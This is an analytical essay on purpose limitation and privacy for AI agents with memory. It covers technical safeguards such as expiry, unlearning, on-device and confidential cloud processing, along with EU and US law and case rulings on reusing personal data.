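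When memories are kept separate, users have to repeat information and they get worse advice. For example, an AI travel agent that can't see the health memory of a woman prone to seizures might book her an overnight flight, even though lack of sleep can trigger them.

The company also controls whether memories stay separate. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing Claude's memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out broader tasks. Something a user mentioned in a chat can now influence those tasks. Many users will welcome this, and Anthropic let them view and edit the remembered topics at the same time. But a company with this control could also merge memories for advertising.

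### Automatic expiry

Most function creep takes months or years, so data kept for only a day are unlikely to be repurposed. A company that changes its advertising policy in October can't apply the new policy to a chat it deleted in March. In an agent with automatic expiry, each entry has an end date, and a program regularly deletes expired entries. If a user creates 20 entries a day, a store with a 24-hour limit holds about 20 entries, and one with a one-year limit holds 7,300.

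Choosing when stored memory should expire is hard. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends making it inaccessible once nobody needs it, but a diagnosis that is no longer needed tonight may be useful again at a check-up in six months. More sophisticated rules don't necessarily solve this. Lin and colleagues describe a simulation of several deletion policies, with sensitivity as one of the factors, in which the policies differed in usefulness and cost but not significantly in privacy.

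The user has to trust that the company will delete its backups too, and that it will be legally free to do so. The court order in the New York Times case, for example, overrode OpenAI's 30-day limit on temporary chats. Expiry can also miss information that has been copied into another form. If an agent writes a monthly summary before the chats expire, a diagnosis mentioned in them passes into the summary and perhaps into the next one.

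### Deleting what was made from the data

Deleting the referral letter doesn't delete the summaries and index entries made from it, because each is a separate record. The letter is even harder to remove from a model trained on it. Each training example slightly changes a huge number of the model's parameters, and many other examples change the same ones, so a company can't find and delete the letter's effect.

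If the memory software has recorded its sources, the company can follow the links forward from the letter.

| Item | Made from | What to do once the letter is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Saved diagnosis | The letter | Delete it |
| Index entry | The saved diagnosis | Delete it |
| Monthly summary | The letter, a calendar and 12 other emails | Write it again from the other sources |
| Rule to offer late mornings | The diagnosis and three bookings | Keep it only if the bookings justify it |
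| Trained model | Thousands of conversations, including this one | Retrain it, or train it not to give the fact away |

Lin and colleagues describe a method called SBU that deletes items that came only from the removed source, marks items that also drew on other sources as invalid, and trains the model to give uninformative answers about the removed material. In a test with public medical questions, the share of searches that retrieved deleted material fell from 100% to zero. The training changes the model's answers but doesn't erase the removed material's influence on its parameters.

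Another test, AfterDeleteBench, compares an agent that has deleted a fact with one that never received it. Jarin and colleagues' audit had no such control. The test gives the software a complete record of sources, which agents in everyday use may not have. If the woman later writes "because of my seizures", that message is a new source, and software that follows links from the letter won't find it. Connected apps can also supply the fact again, so Google tells Gemini users that they may have to disconnect the app as well as delete the relevant chats.

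Asking an agent to forget something may not delete it. In a system called Reglos, the request adds a marker to the memory, and the software tells the model to avoid the fact. The agent stops mentioning the fact, but the marker alone doesn't remove it from storage, where the company or the police could still find it. Users can delete selected entries separately. Nearly half of the people in the FENCE trial relied on asking the agent to forget.

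For some simple models, mathematicians can guarantee that removing a training example leaves almost the same model as never having used it. The guarantee depends on conditions that large language models don't meet. Removal can also expose the data, because someone who can query the model before and after may work out what was removed. Leaving private messages out of training is much easier than removing them later.

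### Processing on the user's device

A user can also run the whole agent on her own computer or phone. She downloads the model once, the agent's memory stays in a file on her disk, and her processor computes each answer. The company has no conversations to train on, use for advertising or give to the police. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, find AI in messaging apps less worrying when it runs entirely on the device. The user still has to trust the makers of the app and the operating system not to upload the memory file.

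Small devices can't run the best models. At four bits per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters, like FENCE's classifier, needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion would need 500 gigabytes. In FENCE's test, the local model missed about three times as many labels as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives some idea of the loss in quality.

Some people's computers can't run even small models. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app whose model runs on most mainstream computers but not on older ones. Owners of older computers can pay to use the same model in the cloud. People who can't afford a new device may therefore have to send more of their data to someone else.

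HomeLLaMA, a home assistant that Lin and colleagues discuss, keeps its profile of the user at home but can ask a cloud model for help. Before sending a request, it disguises it and asks the user for approval. In a 25-day laboratory study, ten people gave it feedback, and it used the local profile to adapt to them. Each request can reveal something to the cloud service, but the service doesn't receive the profile.

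### Cloud processing closed to the operator

Cloud companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the way to their servers. But a prompt is unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing is meant to protect it during processing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the people and software running the machine can't read it. The hardware also signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the program inside. The user's device checks this certificate before sending anything private, a step called attestation.

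Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a phone sends a request to an AI model on protected servers. The phone first gets an anonymous token from a server that checks the device without access to the request. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, checks the first protected server and sends it the encrypted request. That server forwards the request only to machines that have also passed checks. The model answers, and the system discards the data when the session ends. Google says its administrators can't see the data even in an emergency.

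The servers in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, keep nothing after a request, and no employee has special access while they run. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also use Google's data centres for demanding work, such as tool use by agents. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a version of Gemini made for Apple.

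If these systems work as described, staff can't collect old conversations for training, and a warrant for last month's requests would produce nothing. But attestation only identifies a program and doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that runs inside the protected area and picks advertisements would pass if the company had approved it. Google already allows one secondary use, which is viewing anonymous statistics with noise added to hide individuals.

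The user also has to trust the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that these environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. The separation is weaker when one company does both, as Google does with the chips that run its models and Apple did with its original servers. On Google's cloud, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak data. Moving to Google's cloud may therefore have made Apple's users less dependent on a single company.

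Outside checks have been incomplete. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system but excluded the underlying AMD platform and the phone apps. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs, which can show that a program has changed but not what it does, whereas Apple publishes the programs themselves. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

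Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that auditors also found several serious flaws that compromised privacy in WhatsApp's protected system for AI features such as message summaries. They found the flaws before the system launched, and Meta fixed them. The fingerprint covers only what the designers include in it, so a setting they leave out can change how the system behaves without changing the certificate.

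Smaller providers have suffered breaches, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two from November 2026. Phala's server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, while NEAR AI's attackers used a flaw in software inside the protected area. Publishing code helps only if someone notices its flaws, and Miller admits to being one of several volunteers who reviewed the code of another provider, Venice, and missed a weakness in its encryption.

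dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, argues that confidential computing is a shaky defence against an operator as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in private chats should run it locally. That is good advice for people with a capable enough device. For everyone else the usual alternative is an ordinary server, where the company can read the conversation, and a protected server with some undiscovered flaws is probably still better than that.

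Protected processing also has drawbacks. Meta's Incognito Chat, which uses it, handles only text, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Protected processing also makes dangerous users harder to spot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an automated safety check for business customers in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a system like this, OpenAI's staff would have had no conversation to read when they debated whether to call the police. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have fully protected processing yet, because OpenAI only began testing it in November, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026).

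Because the Apple and Google systems discard data after each request or session, an agent has to keep its persistent memory somewhere else. Lin and colleagues describe Opal, which stores encrypted memories in the cloud while the user's device holds the main key. Only attested software can decrypt the memories. Opal also hides which entries the agent reads, because an operator who saw the agent open the same entry before every clinic visit could guess what it contained. A counter on the user's device helps detect when an operator secretly restores an old copy of the memories, such as one that still includes a deleted diagnosis.

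### Connectors, seized devices and software updates

An agent that runs locally or on protected servers still has to send readable data to other services. If it books a medical appointment, for example, the clinic must be able to read the booking, and the mail provider still has the referral letter. Better protection may also encourage people to connect more of their data. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, reports that to run errands across apps, Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Apple may never see most of that data, but each errand can pass some of it to another company.

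Local memory is also available to anyone who can unlock the device, including the police or a suspicious partner. An agent's memory may list on one page facts that would take effort to find in ten years of email. Expiry helps because police who seize a phone can't read entries that its software has already properly erased. Police also have to seize phones one at a time, so they can't search everyone's agent memories at once, as they can search Flock's cameras.

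A software update can change any of these designs. Apple's devices accept whatever server software Apple approves, and Apple said that its protections on Google's cloud would reach full strength gradually over the summer of 2026. The journal app that jer and extro describe is stricter. Its list of acceptable server software is part of the open-source program on the user's computer, so the company can't change the list without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. But many people install updates automatically, so this protects them only if someone reads the new version and objects in time.

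An update cannot recover a conversation that the old version never stored or has fully erased. Local memory is less secure against updates, because a single new version of the app could upload years of it.

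## What the law requires and how it is enforced

In the EU, Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, and Article 6(4) gives the criteria for judging compatibility. Under these articles, a company that runs an agent can use personal data for a new purpose only if the person consents, if the company can show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, or if a law authorises the new use and that use is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security.

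### Three reuses of one letter

To show compatibility, the company has to consider at least the five factors in the table. Suppose the woman's agent opened her neurologist's letter to book an appointment, and the company now wants to use it for three other purposes.

| Factor | Reminding her to renew a prescription | Choosing advertisements | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with the booking | Close, since both serve her care | Almost none | Weak, through a better assistant later |
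| Context and relationship | She relies on the agent for help | She gave access for a booking | She would hardly expect it |
| Type of data | Health | Health | Health |
| Consequences for her | Helpful, unless someone else sees the screen | Companies target her illness | A small risk that the model repeats details |
| Safeguards | Only she receives it | Advertisers never see the letter | The company can remove names first |
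| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible | Probably incompatible |

Article 6(4) of the GDPR doesn't assign weights to its compatibility factors and lets companies consider others, so careful lawyers can reach different answers. The company also makes the first assessment itself, and a regulator may not review it for years. But each new purpose must be compared with the purpose for which the data was collected. A company therefore can't justify using booking data for advertising by changing the purpose in small steps, each close to the one before.

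The reminder passes easily. The advertising almost certainly fails because marketing is unrelated to a medical booking, even though hiding the letter from advertisers is a real safeguard. Training is harder to judge. A company can argue that better models improve the service the woman uses, but her booking didn't depend on training, and the company can't easily remove the letter from a trained model.

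Companies usually defend training as a separate purpose with its own legal ground, legitimate interests, which lets a company use data without consent if it has a genuine need that people's rights don't outweigh. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne accepted this argument when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. Public posts are very different from private documents such as a neurologist's letter, and the Irish regulator has said that training on private messages extracted by agents breaks the GDPR.

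Even for a compatible purpose, Article 9 bans the use of data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. For a consumer agent, the most likely exception is explicit consent. Even the prescription reminder probably requires the woman's explicit consent for the agent to keep her diagnosis.

### Is "personal assistance" specific enough?

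The result of the test depends on how the company described its original purpose. If it collected the letter for "booking appointments", advertising is plainly a different purpose. If it collected the letter for "personal assistance", it could claim that telling her about a new epilepsy drug is assistance too.

The EU's data protection regulators wrote in their *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) that phrases like "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" are usually too vague without more detail. The British regulator, the ICO, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, that organisations using agents could set purposes so broadly that they cover every possible operation. It adds that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in future.

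"Personal assistance" describes a service, as "banking" does, and is too broad to be the only purpose. A company could meet the requirement by treating each task as a purpose, so that the agent reads the letter to make this booking. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, comes close to this view in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). The council, which worked with the French data protection regulator, CNIL, wants companies to make sure that an agent uses data only to carry out the tasks its user gives it.

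Persistent memory doesn't fit this approach well, because the software saves a fact for tasks that don't exist yet. The company could state a separate purpose for memory, such as "remembering health needs for future medical bookings", and ask the woman to agree to it when the agent first saves a diagnosis. That purpose would be specific enough to rule out using the diagnosis for car insurance, unlike a blanket purpose such as "to personalise your experience".

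### Who is the controller?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts only on the controller's instructions. For a consumer agent, the company that runs it will usually be a controller, because it designs the memory, decides how long to keep entries and chooses any further uses. The woman decides to book an appointment, but the GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal or household activities.

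At work, the employer is normally the controller and the agent's provider is its processor. If the provider trains models on employees' chats for its own benefit, Article 28 makes it a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties.

Responsibility gets harder to trace when one company's agent calls on others. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a clothing shop whose website contained Facebook's "Like" button, the EU's Court of Justice considered responsibility for each data operation separately. The shop shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same logic, a hotel that builds another company's agent into its website could be jointly responsible for passing on guests' messages, but not for that company's later use of them for advertising.

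Someone who wants a fact deleted may still not know whom to ask. CIANum points out that they may be unable to find out which agent collected it, where it ended up and which company is responsible for it. It proposes a record of each task that shows the user what data the agents used, which outside services they contacted and when. According to ICO, the organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible even if the agent acted by itself and repurposed information in ways its developers didn't foresee.

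### The brother's rights

The woman's brother, who wrote to her about his seizures, has rights under the GDPR even though he never used the agent. The company normally has to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. He can object to uses that rely on legitimate interests, but only if he knows about them.

Article 9 of the GDPR could better protect a man who messages his sister about his seizures, because they are health data and she can't give explicit consent for him. Read literally, though, it would cause problems even for ordinary email, since every mail provider stores messages about other people's illnesses. A workable distinction is between a company keeping his message on her behalf, which resembles looking after her letters, and using it for the company's own purposes. Using it that way would require an exception that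 covers him, and it is hard to see which one would.

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive also protects the confidentiality of communications by forbidding others to intercept or store messages without the consent of "the users concerned", which seems to include both sender and recipient. But its preamble treats an email's transmission as complete once the recipient collects it from the server, so a message that has been in the inbox for a month may fall outside the ban.

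### Limits from the EU's highest court

Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied about a third of its private customers' records into a test database after a server fault in 2018. It forgot to delete the copy, and about 18 months later an ethical hacker accessed the data of some 322,000 people. In *Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice held that using customer data for such testing could be compatible with the original purpose of collecting it, because customers would expect their provider to fix faults in the service they pay for. But Digi could keep the copy only as long as the tests required.

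The ruling gives companies a useful argument for using real data to debug an agent. It gives much less support for using that data to train a general model, because training is further from what the customer asked for and has no obvious end date.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) came from a German order that stopped Meta from combining Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without proper consent. The court held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, because people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect such advertising without their consent. Users must also be free to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version if necessary.

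More importantly for connectors, the court also held that if a company collects a batch of data whose items it can't separate at the time, and one item is sensitive, Article 9's ban covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. Suppose one email in a thousand mentions somebody's health, religion or another protected subject. A connector that copies 3,000 emails into an index has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of copying at least one such email. A company could avoid the problem by fetching only the referral letter, for which the woman can give explicit consent.

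*Schrems v Meta* (2024) limits reuse even where a company has a legal ground for advertising. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received advertisements aimed at gay men although his Facebook profile didn't mention his orientation. The court held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without limits on time or type of data. Schrems had mentioned his orientation at a public event, but the court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about it from outside the platform. An agent company that used its entire memory of a user for advertising, however old the entries, would have the same problem.

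### Combining data across services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds stricter rules for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service, such as Google Search, with data from its other services, or to use data from one in the other. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

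This rule is more useful for connectors than the compatibility test because no one has to judge how closely two purposes are related. Google would need consent to combine Gmail with Search in Europe even if it had a strong argument that the purposes were compatible. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule by making users choose between paying and having their data combined for advertising.

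The DMA has large gaps, however. It applies only to designated companies and services, so a newer agent provider may escape it. The act allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants, but its first designations in 2023 included none. The Cologne court also read the ban on combining data narrowly. It held that Meta could put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set because Meta was not linking the records of any particular user.

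### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon loosen the GDPR's rules for AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would treat developing and using AI as a legitimate interest. Another would treat reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, without applying the five factors, and would define research broadly enough to include work with a commercial aim.

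Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states' draft explicitly opposed the AI clause. But the position they agreed on 21 October, described in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the clause as Article 88bis. They did reject the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

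noyb's *AI*, a response from the privacy group that Schrems founded, calls the new clause "digital expropriation". According to noyb, it would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including chats that people wrote decades ago. The text refers to safeguards, such as the right to object, but noyb says that these would apply anyway. White describes the clause more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground for training and the need for appropriate safeguards.

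noyb is right to worry about the words "in the context of AI", since an agent's advertising system could fall within them. But a legal ground and a compatible purpose are separate requirements. Unless lawmakers also change Article 5, a company with a legitimate interest in training would still have to explain how training fits the purpose for which it collected a neurologist's letter. A clause written to make training easier would nevertheless strengthen its argument, and regulators might hesitate to use purpose limitation to block what the legislature had just encouraged.

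None of this is law yet. The EU institutions can't begin negotiating until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October, and noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy alone.

### What regulators say about agents

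Several European bodies published papers on agents in 2026, and they agree that existing data protection law applies. The papers differ more in legal weight than in content. The ICO, the British regulator, describes its report as "early thoughts". According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO expressly says the report is neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations.

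The French CIANum paper gives the most practical advice on memory. It recommends that each agent have its own isolated memory, that entries expire automatically, and that users be able to open separate sessions for different uses. It also calls on the European Data Protection Board to write recommendations for agents. The EU's AI Act, which applies in full from 2027, has no rules specific to agents.

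Spain's regulator, the AEPD, issued guidance in February. According to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, the guidance separates an agent's working memory, used for the current task, from the memory it keeps for long-term learning. Both may contain personal data and need controls. The guidance also covers people deploying agents by themselves without adequate oversight, which can bring a mailbox into an organisation's systems before anyone has set a purpose for reading it.

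The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, is preparing guidelines under Convention 108, its 1981 data protection treaty. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), published in May, states that a risk assessment doesn't make a use lawful. If the assessment finds a use incompatible with the convention, the organisation should redesign or abandon it. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) interprets the draft as warning that many familiar agent designs fit poorly with long-standing principles.

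A later draft, dated 26 August, has a section on agents. It recommends limiting each agent's credentials to its assigned task and separating permission to read data from permission to change or send it, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). The committee scheduled adoption for its November meeting. Adoption wouldn't make the guidelines law, because the draft states that they add no obligations to those in the treaty.

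| Text | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | Yes, for designated gatekeepers |
| Digital Omnibus | No, still a proposal |
| Report by the ICO | No, and not formal guidance |
| Note by CIANum | No, advice to companies and regulators |
| Spanish guidance | No, but it explains duties that do bind |
| Council of Europe guidelines | No, they explain a treaty that binds states |

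These papers can still influence legal outcomes. A company that gives its shopping agent access to medical memories can no longer claim that nobody foresaw the problem, and a court could consult the papers when deciding what a careful company would have done.

### Changed promises in American law

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so enforcement depends largely on what a company promised. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds the woman's clinic and her health insurer but generally not an agent that she chose herself, so it generally would not protect her diagnosis there, though many people assume it would.

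In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then rented them to marketers and rewrote its policy to allow this. The settlement barred it from applying such a change to data it already held unless customers actively agreed. Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

Twitter's case is closer to function creep. From 2013 to 2019 the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertisements. More than 140 million people supplied these details. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 and had to stop profiting from the data.

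In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on existing data could be unfair or deceptive. It can also require a company to delete models built from misused data, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition. Deletion deters reuse better than a small fine because it takes away what the company gained.

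This approach is weak against a company that never promised to keep email out of advertising, because using it that way breaks no promise. The FTC can still argue that the use is unfair, but then it must show substantial harm that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It also generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this law. It could fine Twitter only because the company had broken an earlier settlement.

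### California and Maryland

Some states now limit use directly. California requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Its regulations refer to consumers' reasonable expectations and list factors such as their relationship with the company, the type of information and the clarity of the company's disclosures. A company needs consent for any use that does not meet these requirements. The test resembles both the GDPR's and the American committee's standard of 1973.

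California's attorney general used the rule in July 2025 against Healthline, a health information website. Healthline had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, and some titles suggested that the reader had a particular diagnosis. It agreed to pay $1.55 million and to stop sharing such titles. An agent passing on the subject line of a neurologist's letter would be hard to distinguish from Healthline sharing those titles. But consumers can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on state officials choosing to bring a case.

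Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026 onward, is stricter. A company may collect only what it reasonably needs to provide a product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, use or share health and other sensitive data only when strictly necessary for that product or service. The law also bans the sale of sensitive data, even with consent.

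The booking agent could therefore read the letter, but its company would struggle to justify using the diagnosis for advertising, however carefully it worded the settings page. Maryland's approach suits agents because it starts from what the user asked for. Its weak point is the word "service", because a company that sells "a personal assistant that knows you" will argue that remembering everything is strictly necessary to provide it. This is the same as the European argument about "personal assistance".

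### The government's "routine use"

The Privacy Act limits data sharing between federal agencies. It would not cover ChatGPT, but it would cover an assistant that a benefits agency ran for claimants if the agency stored the records under claimants' names or numbers. An agency may disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", which the act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must announce a new routine use at least 30 days in advance and let the public comment.

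Agencies write these announcements themselves, often in broad terms, and few people read them. A federal appeals court tried to limit the exception in *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989). Investigators had sent a marine reservist's criminal investigation file to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The court held that compatibility requires a meaningful degree of convergence between the purpose of collection and the purpose of disclosure, and that the record's relevance to the recipient isn't enough.

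That test is sound, but someone has to sue to enforce it. Judge Sooknanan set aside the expanded citizenship checks, partly because the government had not given proper notice, but they were back in operation within months while the appeals continued. The act also has a law enforcement exception that lets an agency disclose a record at another agency's written request without showing compatibility.

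### Records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover information people had voluntarily given to others, such as bank records and the numbers they dialled. If courts applied this third-party doctrine without limit, an agent's entire memory would be unprotected, because a company holds all of it.

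The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, raised the same issue for only a few hours of location data.

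Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia used a geofence warrant to ask Google which phones had been near the bank around the time of the crime. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining his location data was a search, even though he had switched on Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito disagreed, writing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

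Kagan's reasoning should help people who use agents, because connecting a mailbox is becoming ordinary. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of email. But *Chatrie* concerned location data, and no Supreme Court ruling yet covers an agent's stored summaries and inferences.

According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the Supreme Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on sufficient evidence. Their answer matters for agents too, because police could ask a provider to identify everyone who discussed a certain subject with its assistant, much as they asked Google to identify everyone near a bank. If courts accept such warrants, the Constitution would slow bulk searches of agent memories but not prevent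 them.

The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government. It doesn't stop a company from using a diagnosis for advertising, voluntarily reporting a user or, in most cases, selling data that an agency then buys. Google's decision to keep location histories on users' phones, announced in December 2023, has probably done more to limit geofence warrants than the ruling will, because it leaves the company with no central store for police to search.

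### Police and security exceptions in Europe

The GDPR doesn't cover police work, which has its own directive. Under that directive, police may reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. National security lies largely outside EU law. Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict people's rights by statute for aims such as preventing crime, as long as they respect the essence of those rights.

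So when the company that runs an agent receives a valid police order for the woman's memories, purpose limitation gives it no grounds to refuse. Protection has to come from limits on the order. The Court of Justice has set strict limits on access to retained phone records, and in *Landeck* (2024) it extended some protection to seized phones, where an agent's locally stored memories would be. In that case, Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone after customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. The court required prior approval from a judge or an independent body, except in urgent cases, but refused to limit such searches to serious crime.

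Cross-border requests for data have become faster since August 2026, when authorities in one EU country gained the power to order many online providers in another to produce data directly. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content require a judge's approval and, in most cases, an offence that can carry at least three years in prison. The rules cover services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, and these plausibly include agents with persistent memory.

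### New consent and late enforcement

Consent lets a company adopt a purpose that would fail the compatibility test. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A sentence buried in updated terms doesn't meet those conditions, but a clear screen shown while the woman is trying to book a flight might meet them. Many people will accept such a screen to get on with what they were doing.

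Enforcement often comes after a new use has become normal. In May 2018, on the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram had made users accept personalised advertising as part of their contract. The Irish regulator announced fines of €390 million in January 2023. In the German case against Meta's combining of data, the European ruling came more than four years after the order. Schrems first sued Facebook in 2014 and won his ruling on advertising ten years later.

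Delay can make breaking the rule profitable. If a new use of data earns a company €200 million a year, and a regulator stops it after five years and imposes a €390 million fine, the company is still €610 million ahead. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of purpose limitation, which would change this calculation for the largest companies, but only if regulators impose fines close to the maximum.

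A regulation adopted in 2025 should speed up cross-border investigations. From April 2027, regulators will generally have 15 months to finish them, with up to a year more for complex ones. Appeals will still add time.

Intervening before launch is much faster than intervening afterwards. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator reviews AI products while companies are still designing them. This probably works better against function creep than fines do, because no business depends on the new use yet. But the scheme is voluntary, and the regulator may never review a small change to an existing agent.

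### Is the principle still workable?

Some scholars think it is impossible to comply with purpose limitation. Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the GDPR clashes with large-scale data analysis, whose value lies in finding patterns that nobody had in mind when collecting the data, because a company can't state a purpose it hasn't thought of. Zarsky expected the rule either to hold back European innovation or to go widely unenforced. The argument is stronger for general-purpose AI, because a company that trains such a model doesn't know most of the tasks people will give it.

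In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins proposed replacing the separate purpose test with a legitimate interest test. Whenever an organisation collects, uses, reuses or destroys data, it would have to serve a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to people. The test would still block some uses even if the person had clicked "agree", which addresses the problem of tired users accepting everything.

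Their test gives good results in several of the woman's cases. It would allow an agent to warn her about a medicine that can trigger seizures, though nobody had listed that purpose, and to tell a paramedic about her epilepsy. But the test has no fixed starting point. The company weighs its own interests against hers each time, and after several changes of use, the new use is no longer compared with the original booking. Dropping that comparison would remove one of the few checks on function creep.

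In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue for extending purpose limitation to trained models, because the main danger has moved from the data to the model. In their example, researchers train a model on data from psychiatric patients, with consent, to help detect mental illness. Someone later uses the model to screen job applicants. If the model contains no personal data about the patients, the GDPR's limits on their data no longer restrict the model's reuse, and that reuse harms the applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore tie each model to the purposes its developers trained it for.

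That closes a gap for specialised models. A rule that a diagnostic model may not assess job applicants is clear, and a regulator could check compliance. A clear rule is much harder to write for a general model that answers questions about tax, poetry and epilepsy. A purpose broad enough to cover all those uses would restrict very little, so a list of forbidden uses might be more practical.

Limited evidence suggests that personalisation doesn't always require companies to keep all of a user's data. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested recommendation systems on reduced amounts of data about each user. The average quality of recommendations often fell only slightly, though it fell more for some users than for others. Recommending films is far simpler than running someone's calendar, so the result doesn't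 apply directly to agents.

The critics' argument is stronger for training than for connectors. A developer may not know what a general model will be used for, but an agent usually opens a particular message for a purpose the user has just given it. Loosening the law for training therefore gives no reason to loosen it for connectors. Moerel herself objects to the Omnibus and, according to White, argues that the Commission's original proposals on AI training "create more issues than they simplify".
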